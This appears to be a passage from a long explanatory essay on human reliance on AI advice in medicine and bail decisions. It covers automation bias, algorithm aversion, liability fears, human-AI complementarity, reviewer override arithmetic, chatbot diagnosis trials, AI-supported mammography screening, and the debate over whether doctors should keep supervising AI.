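*Augmentation or erosion?* rightly treats the effect of fluency as plausible but untested. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis in either polished prose or a few blunt words. Fluency isn't necessary for over-reliance, since the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed a bare rating. It may matter more for how easily people recover from bad advice, because a page of convincing reasons gives a doctor more to refute. Explicit warnings can counteract some over-reliance. They raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

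### The fear of being sued

A doctor may also follow an AI she doesn't believe, because she could lose a lawsuit if she rejects its advice. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors invented malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed something serious on a scan. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the problem than if the AI had also missed it. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient in a case about a brain bleed and 78.7 per cent in a case about lung cancer.

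A smaller share of jurors ruled against the radiologist when the researchers told them the AI's error rate. That makes sense, because the rate shows how weak a single warning can be as evidence. As with the positive tests in Gigerenzer's breast cancer example, most warnings of a rare condition can be false even if the AI catches nearly every case. Jurors who know only that this warning was correct may think the radiologist ignored an obvious danger, especially since they are prone to hindsight bias.

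In the threshold model, fear of a lawsuit can change treatment. In the earlier case, the threshold was 10 per cent because a miss did nine times the harm of a false alarm. If the doctor also counts the harm a lawsuit would do to her, a miss may seem 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and her threshold falls to 5 per cent. When an AI then flags a patient whose risk she puts at 7 per cent, she will order a test that, on balance, isn't in the patient's interest. Bernstein worries about such "defensive medicine", which costs money and frightens patients.

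A doctor's estimate of the risk may be perfectly calibrated, in which case training her to resist automation bias wouldn't help. The pressure to accept the AI's advice comes from her legal position. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) reports that doctors are supposed to rely on AI to reduce errors but are responsible for deciding when to override it. Bettelheim cites research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than the companies that sell the AI or the health systems that adopt it.

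The American Medical Association wants laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If such a law protected doctors who followed wrong AI advice but not those who rejected correct advice, accepting whatever the AI recommended would become even safer for doctors.

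## When do people reject AI advice they should accept?

Doctors sometimes ignore correct AI advice, which can harm patients as much as following wrong advice. One cause is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm is more accurate. But people also discount advice from other people, and sometimes they don't ask for advice at all. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 101 American physicians worked on cases that generalists had sent to specialists. The physicians did better with access to AI than without it, yet some with access never used it. Those who used it scored higher still, although more capable physicians may have been keener to try it.

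### After seeing the algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on this question. In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They used real applications to predict each applicant's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

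One group of participants first saw how the model did on 15 applicants. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how accurate they were, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies, but people who had seen it perform chose it less often than people who hadn't, even when they had watched it beat the human. Fifteen forecasts are a small sample. If a model is closer to the truth for 60 per cent of all applicants, the human will still be closer for most of a random 15 about one time in five. Someone who saw that happen could sensibly bet on the human, but this doesn't justify the same choice by people who saw the model win.

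Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. A driver will forgive themselves for taking a bad detour on a hunch, but may stop using a navigation app that suggests one.

People also tend to think that humans are better than algorithms at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. This is partly right, since a fixed formula doesn't learn. But participants in the first study got no feedback during the ten paid forecasts, so they had no new results to learn from.

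### A little control

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had done on a maths test. They told everyone beforehand that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three groups then chose between the model's forecasts and their own, and each group had different rules about changing the model's forecasts.

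| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32% |
| Replace up to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

People who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by only 4.7 on average. Both groups with some control made more accurate forecasts than the group with none, mainly because more of them used the model. In a later study in the series, people were about as willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts only slightly as when they could change them a lot.

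People's adjustments often make a model's forecasts worse, but allowing them can still reduce the overall error if it persuades more people to use the model. Suppose the model is off by 17.5 percentiles on average, people who adjust it are off by 18.5, and people forecasting on their own are off by 25. If 32 per cent of people use the model when they can't adjust it, and the rest forecast on their own, the average error across everyone is 22.6. If allowing adjustments raises use to 76 per cent, the average error falls to 20.1.

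Letting people make small changes to an AI's advice suits numerical forecasts better than decisions such as whether to operate, which a doctor can't adjust slightly. A tight limit on changes would also rule out the large correction needed when a person knows a decisive fact that the AI wasn't given.

### How far advice moves people

A choice between a human and an algorithm shows which one people prefer, but not how much they would use advice from each. For that, researchers ask for an estimate, give advice, and ask again. They then calculate

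weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 100, hears advice of 60 and settles on 80, the weight of advice is (80 − 100)/(60 − 100) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it completely.

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured the weight people gave to advice and found the opposite of aversion. In one experiment, people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, which some thought came from an algorithm and others thought came from people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people, according to Mimikama's *People's opinions are given less attention than machine advice*. Lay people also gave more weight to the algorithm when they predicted how popular songs would be and how attractive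 one person would find another.

Even 0.45 may be too low. If a person's errors and an adviser's errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate weight is

best weight = person's error variance / (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

When someone combines their own estimate with an adviser's, and the two have independent, unbiased errors, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5 if both are equally accurate. It rises to 0.8 if the adviser's errors have half the standard deviation of the person's. People can therefore prefer algorithms to human advisers and still give too little weight to both.

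Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals who regularly make forecasts. These professionals discounted advice from both people and algorithms, and they relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

### Why some experiments find aversion and others appreciation

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people became more averse to using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg's participants generally received advice without seeing how the algorithm had performed before. Doctors who have used a hospital AI for a year will have seen it fail, so their situation is closer to that of Dietvorst's participants than Logg's.

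People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that people preferred the algorithm's estimate less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another person's. Many people think highly of their own judgement, so they may reject an algorithm's advice without distrusting algorithms. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing an algorithm err made people less willing to use it even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

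People are also less willing to use algorithms on matters of taste. Earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review in *Algorithm Appreciation* found that people preferred friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. But with logic problems, people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from a computer. The paper also raises the possibility that people are more open to algorithms when deciding for others than for themselves.

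Chiara Longoni and colleagues (2019) proposed that people resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is unique about them, a concern they called "uniqueness neglect". Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor. Later experiments on AI that supports a doctor have given mixed results, according to *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*.

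Feeling unique is poor evidence of being medically unusual. Most people with pneumonia, for example, have much the same illness, however different their lives are. But a patient with a rare combination of illnesses may be right to worry that a model was trained on few similar cases.

In 2025 Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies in a meta-analysis and found that people preferred AI when they thought that it was more capable than humans and that the task didn't need personal treatment. Otherwise, they tended to prefer humans. So the same patient might welcome an AI that searches a scan for tumours but object to one that chooses the treatment. These preferences depend on people's beliefs, and people can be wrong about both an AI's ability and their own need for personal treatment.

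### Radiologists and the evidence they share with an AI

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz (2023) studied how professionals combine an AI's judgement with their own by having 180 radiologists read old chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various conditions. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both, and sometimes saw neither.

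The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. The AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. Confident predictions helped the radiologists, but uncertain ones made them less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the result to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. If a faint shadow looks like pneumonia to both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than the radiologist thinks.

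When the AI is more accurate, ignoring this overlap also leads a radiologist to give her own reading too much weight. Suppose her errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the AI's have one of 5. If the errors were independent, the best weight on the AI would be 0.8, as in the earlier formula. When they are correlated, the formula becomes

best weight = (person's variance − c) / (person's variance + AI's variance − 2c)

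where c, the covariance, is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, c is 0.5 × 10 × 5 = 25, and the best weight is (100 − 25)/(100 + 25 − 50) = 1. Her own reading then adds nothing useful, because mixing it in brings back mistakes the AI already shares, along with extra ones of her own. Her mean squared error would be 25 if she adopted the AI's estimate, 28 with a weight of 0.8, and about 48 with the 0.45 that Logg's participants gave an algorithm. A real radiologist may know something the AI doesn't, such as the patient's history, and that gives her a good reason to keep some weight on her own view.

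According to ACP Hospitalist's *When AI plays doctor* (2025), the study concluded that, unless things change, cases should go "to humans or to AI, but rarely to AI assisted humans".

Doctors sometimes give AI more weight. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images and then saw an AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, almost always correctly. They rejected its advice in the other 104 and were right in only 33.

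Professors of otology rejected the AI's recommendation in 34 per cent of disagreements, compared with 16 per cent for senior residents (doctors near the end of their specialist training). The professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it, and the senior residents were right in 14 of 30. The professors therefore don't seem to have been better at judging when to reject the AI's advice, although the numbers are small. The AI was very accurate on these images, and rejecting a weaker one would have caused fewer errors.

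### Prejudice, ordinary discounting and caution

A doctor who gives an AI's advice too little weight may be prejudiced against machines, or may also underweight advice from colleagues. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by giving doctors identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a colleague. Suppose the best weight is 0.60, and doctors give 0.35 to the AI and 0.40 to the colleague. They underweight the AI's advice by 0.25, of which 0.05 is prejudice against machines and 0.20 is the discount they also apply to a colleague's advice.

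*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated consultation advice from an AI as highly as advice from a human specialist. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. This suggests little prejudice against AI, but it doesn't rule out under-reliance, because physicians who rejected half of all good advice regardless of its source would also adopt AI and human recommendations at similar rates.

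Lay people seem to slightly prefer human sources. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* describes an experiment in which about 1,500 people judged health advice from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The source explained about 3 per cent of the variation in how credible they found the advice, and about 1 per cent of the variation in whether they thought someone should follow it. Dolan (2026) reports in *People trust human nurses more than AI* that people found the human nurse more credible, but what the advice said often mattered more than who gave it.

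Caution differs from prejudice and ordinary discounting because it depends on what people know about the tool. A doctor should give an AI's advice less weight if nobody has tested the AI on patients like hers. Good evidence that it works should then change her mind, whereas a prejudiced doctor would still hold back. Many of Dietvorst's participants saw such evidence and rejected the model anyway.

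Patients' attitudes look more like caution. The University of Michigan's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes a study in which patients favoured AI that outperformed general practitioners and at least matched specialists. Michigan Medicine reports that they were also more likely to favour it if they learned that its training data were representative and of high quality. Even so, having a clinician involved made them 18.4 per cent more likely to choose a visit.

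People also become more cautious about AI advice as the stakes rise. A Columbia University survey asked 1,185 American adults about AI replies to patients' messages. Folha de Pernambuco's *Maioria dos pacientes não segue orientações de saúde feitas por IA* reports that 57 per cent preferred a quick AI reply for matters such as appointments and repeat prescriptions. For medical questions, two-thirds would rather wait up to 48 hours for a doctor or nurse to check and edit the AI's answer. People who had experienced discrimination in medical care were more open to AI answers to medical questions, perhaps because they expected less from doctors and nurses. These are stated preferences, and people might choose differently when they are in pain.

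Doctors may also avoid AI because of what their colleagues would think. Yang, Dai and colleagues, in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians to rate a fictional physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.9 when the physician used no AI, 5.0 when the physician used it to verify a decision, and 3.8 when it was the main decision-making tool. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason not to use good advice from an AI, even if she thinks it is right.

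## Does keeping a human in charge of the AI improve decisions?

The usual safeguard against a mistaken AI is a person who makes the final decision. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support doctors, not replace them. People who design medical software have a "fundamental theorem" that a human and a computer together outperform either alone. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that recent results contradict this theorem, because some AI systems have done better alone than doctors who had access to them.

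Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together do better than either alone. This is a stricter test than whether people do better with an AI than without one. If a doctor is right in 70 per cent of cases alone and 80 per cent with an AI's help, the AI has helped the doctor. But if the AI is right in 90 per cent of cases by itself, the patients would have been better off with the AI alone.

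### Better than people, worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments that had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. It expressed the effects as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. On average, people with an AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

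| Experiments | Human and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

The human-AI combinations lost accuracy on tasks that involved choosing between options. Most high-stakes decisions in medicine and the courts are of this kind, such as whether to operate or grant bail.

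AI advice helped people in both of the last two rows, including where the AI was the better judge. There, people with AI advice beat people alone by 0.74, more than the 0.46 they gained where they were better than the AI, but they still fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Adding 0.74 and 0.54 suggests, very roughly, that the AI had led by about 1.3 and that its advice closed a little over half of the gap.

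One team of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

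The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few can have tested chatbots like ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Many of the participants were online workers or students, and results varied a great deal between experiments. Picking the better of the human and the AI after seeing the results also slightly favours working alone, because luck partly decides which one comes out ahead.

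The average also mainly describes systems in which the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, which made up more than 95 per cent of the total. Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but with so much uncertainty that the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers should look for better ways to divide the work, and they don't conclude that combining people with AI is a bad idea.

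### What a reviewer adds and what a reviewer costs

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer finds and corrects 40 of its 100 errors. Accuracy would rise to 94 per cent if the reviewer made no other changes. But the reviewer also reviews the 900 right answers and will sometimes change one to a wrong answer.

| Share of right answers the reviewer overrides | Right answers lost | Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
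| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 94.0% |
| 3% | 27 | 40 | 91.3% |
| 5% | 45 | 40 | 89.5% |

A reviewer who wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the right answers leaves the system slightly worse than the AI alone. The break-even rate is

share of errors corrected × number of errors / number of right answers = 0.4 × 100 / 900 ≈ 4.4 per cent.

The break-even rate falls quickly as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 990 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer still corrects 40 per cent of its errors, the reviewer breaks even by overriding only 0.4 per cent of its right answers. A reviewer who overrides 3 per cent of them would correct 4 errors and create about 30, so the same reviewer who improved the first AI's results would make this one's worse.

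This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed cancer does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary test, and the reviewer's 40 corrections all catch missed cancers while the 45 mistaken overrides all cause unnecessary tests, the review prevents eight times as much harm as it causes. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about rare but very serious errors. A hospital therefore has to know both the number and the kind of errors its reviewers catch and introduce.

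The reviewer could in principle achieve far more. Suppose the reviewer judges every case independently and is right 80 per cent of the time. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the 1,000 cases fall into four zones:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 720 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 180 | 20 |

The person and the AI are both wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, so someone who always knew which to believe would be right 98 per cent of the time. When both are right, the review only takes time. The person should accept the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and keep their own when only they are right. When both are wrong, the patient needs another test or another opinion, because choosing between the two answers can't help.

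Nobody can tell which zone a case is in when making the decision. On a yes-or-no question, the person sees only whether the AI agrees with them. They disagree in 260 cases, and the AI is right in 180 of these, or 69 per cent. To do better than the AI alone, the person must pick the right side in more than 69 per cent of the disagreements, even though one side is always their own opinion. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would give an overall accuracy of 85 per cent, which is worse than always following the AI.

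In practice, the person and the AI usually make some of the same errors, because some cases are hard for everybody. If the person is also wrong in 50 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 20, choosing perfectly between their answers would give 95 per cent accuracy instead of 98. The AI would then be right in 75 per cent of the disagreements, so the person would have to choose even better to be of use.

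### When a person consults a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested how much doctors gain from a chatbot that is good at diagnosis. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they can't have been in the chatbot's training data. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference works, and the other half had only the reference works.

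The graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or contradicted each one, and for sensible next steps. They didn't know which group a physician was in. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. After adjustment the difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is still possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent.

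The score for GPT-4 alone rests on three runs through the six cases, and its lead over the physicians without AI could be as small as 2 points or as large as 30. The researchers had also refined their prompt beforehand, while most of the physicians used such chatbots less than once a month, if at all. The scoring also suited GPT-4 because it gave points for listing every relevant finding, and chatbots readily produce long lists. Even so, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored about the same as physicians without it, although GPT-4 alone scored higher. In the later trial of 101 physicians that *First, do NOHARM* describes, access to AI did improve their work, so the lack of improvement in 2023 is not inevitable.

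Members of the public did worse still in a much larger trial. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a trial of 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined having a medical problem, such as a sudden and severe headache, and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they had considered. Some consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search.

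| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. In 7 of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them relevant, and participants weren't much better than chance at picking out the relevant ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told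 one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people with a chatbot. Both groups chose the right course of action roughly 43 per cent of the time, while the models alone averaged 56 per cent. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more carefully than people playing a part.

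The patient should stay involved, because only the patient can supply the symptoms. The models alone did well because they started from a complete description written by three doctors, which a person at home with a headache doesn't have. GPT-4 had a similar advantage in the trial by Goh and colleagues, because human doctors had examined the patients and recorded the findings.

Tests with real users are also hard to replace with cheaper ones. Bean and colleagues had language models play the participants, and these simulated participants got better results from the chatbots than real people did. Neither the simulations nor the models' scores on medical exam questions reliably predicted where real users would go wrong.

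### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could outperform New York's judges in bail decisions, but they had to simulate its use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges already received an algorithm's recommendation and often overruled it.

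A judge may overrule an algorithm because she wants to release more people, or fewer, than it recommends. To account for such differences in values, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. They counted how many of those released missed a court date or were arrested again. For defendants who stayed in jail, they estimated the outcome using the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges.

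The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 per cent. When they overruled the algorithm, nine judges in ten did worse than it and one in ten did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges chose their overrides no better than at random.

The successful judges had no more experience than the others and overruled the algorithm about as often, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be that they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The doctors who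 ordered more scans after seeing a patient with a blood clot reacted similarly to a striking case.

So an average can hide people whose oversight is valuable. A court could let only its best judges overrule the algorithm, but it couldn't identify them by seniority or confidence. It would need outcomes from many decisions by each judge, and it would have to make the same assumptions as Angelova and colleagues about the defendants in jail.

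Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges better at using the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their earlier behavior afterward. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed when judges followed the recommendations more often.

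An algorithm's recommendation can also sway the judge who is supposed to check it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. One possible reason is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. A judge who decides partly to avoid blame is not a fully independent check on the algorithm.

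### Dividing the work in breast screening

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI instead determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports results from the trial, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read the mammograms the AI rated as low-risk, and two read those it rated as high-risk. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

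The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose within two years or before the next screening round. They are often more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 with double reading.

*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) reports a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers. But the trial had only 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and the true effect could be anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the new system was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they did, but they did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

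Radiologists working with the AI found more cancers at screening than those working without it, 338 compared with 262, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of all cancers with the AI, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. An earlier analysis of the trial found that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

Yet although screening found 76 more cancers, there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers were presumably slow-growing and would otherwise have been found after the two years, or perhaps never. Finding a cancer early may save lives if it would have been found later anyway, but leads only to needless treatment if it never would have been. Results from later screening rounds should help to distinguish these cases.

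This trial is much stronger evidence than a test on written cases because it followed real women for two years and compared two whole ways of working. But it took place in a single country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. No group had its mammograms read by the AI alone, so we can't tell how much the remaining radiologist contributes. The trial does show that a person can stay in charge of every decision while the AI directs attention to where it is most needed.

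### Losing the skill to supervise

A supervisor must be able to do the task well enough to notice the AI's mistakes, and people may lose that ability if the AI usually does the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the best-known evidence, a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

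In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, compared with 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The patients differed somewhat between the two periods the study compared. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other factors, but Zhou points out that they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change either. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma, but they may have got used to searching less actively. Zhou mentions another study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen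 when an AI was helping them. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but either would make examinations without AI worse for patients.

A loss of skill would also complicate the evidence that AI helps. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. If using AI had already made some of the doctors worse at working without it, their lost skill would account for part of that gap. Nobody knows whether this happened, because it depends on which doctors in those trials had used AI before.

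In the override example, a reviewer who corrects 40 of the AI's 100 errors can overrule up to 4.4 per cent of its right answers before making decisions less accurate overall. The reviewer can become less useful even if the AI doesn't change. If lack of practice reduces the corrections to 30, the limit falls to 3.3 per cent.

### Will supervision make medical care worse?

In a JAMA essay published in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that doctors who supervise AI will soon make care worse. In the opening paragraphs, reproduced in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they claim that AI already matches or beats doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They also claim that an AI that is consistently better than people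 alone does better than people and AI together. They conclude that doctors who correct it will usually do harm, and that the gap will grow as AI improves and doctors lose their skills. They expect AI to be ready to work without supervision on some tasks by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the studies behind the first claim. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 difficult cases, compared with 15.9 per cent for physicians, who worked on 302 of them. A Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians on 56 hard cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial with real patients, people with diabetes who used a voice-based AI to help adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more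 than 56 days under ordinary care. The result is impressive, but the task was narrow and had a clear target. Most of the other evidence, like Brodeur and colleagues' study of emergency patients, comes from written or simulated cases.

Emanuel and his co-authors base the second claim on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone, which is weaker than finding that they did worse. They also compare medicine to chess, where teams of people and computers were stronger than computers alone for some years but had fallen behind by 2017. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while a medical AI has only what somebody has told it or written down.

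The override example supports part of the essay's argument. If an AI becomes extremely accurate and doctors keep correcting it as often as they do now, the corrections will do more harm than good, at least when the errors on each side are equally serious. But hospitals have options between leaving the AI unsupervised and letting a doctor change anything. They can limit review to the cases where a doctor is most likely to add something, or use the AI to direct doctors' attention, as in the Swedish trial. The essay makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists.

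epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) objects to the way the essay handles contrary evidence. Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. They have a point, since newer models are generally better. But their own argument also depends on old systems, including the GPT-4 that Goh and colleagues tested in 2023.

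Two of the four also stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which offers AI-based care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check how they chose their studies, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest too. Its chief executive, John Whyte, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that doctors have to stay in the loop and that few people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He also said just performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. Patients do need more from a doctor than tests and a diagnosis, but this doesn't answer the claim that an AI might diagnose better if doctors didn't intervene. A hospital could let an AI diagnose and still have a doctor explain the result and care for the patient.

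In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji raises an objection that is harder to dismiss. He argues that the studies mostly measure steps in the process of care, such as making a diagnosis or following a guideline, and that decades of research on health care quality have shown that improving these steps doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI adviser improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

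Emanuel could reply that the Kenyan trial tested clinicians with AI, the arrangement he expects to fail. The trial can't show whether AI alone would have done better. To find out, researchers would have to compare doctors, AI and the two together on real patients' outcomes, both average results and rare disasters. Medical Economics notes that current rules on liability, regulation and payment make it hard to test AI alone in a working clinic. Researchers could begin with tasks where mistakes are easy to detect and reverse, such as adjusting the dose of a drug whose effects doctors can measure every day.

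## What helps people rely on AI only where it is right?

A remedy for over-reliance on AI has to get people to reject more of the AI's wrong advice while still accepting its right advice.

### Explanations

A doctor who can see an AI's reasons should be able to spot the bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with online workers, about 100 for each version of the experiment. The workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI.

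People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw the AI's confidence figure, and 88 per cent when the AI also explained its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they tended to help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes themselves.

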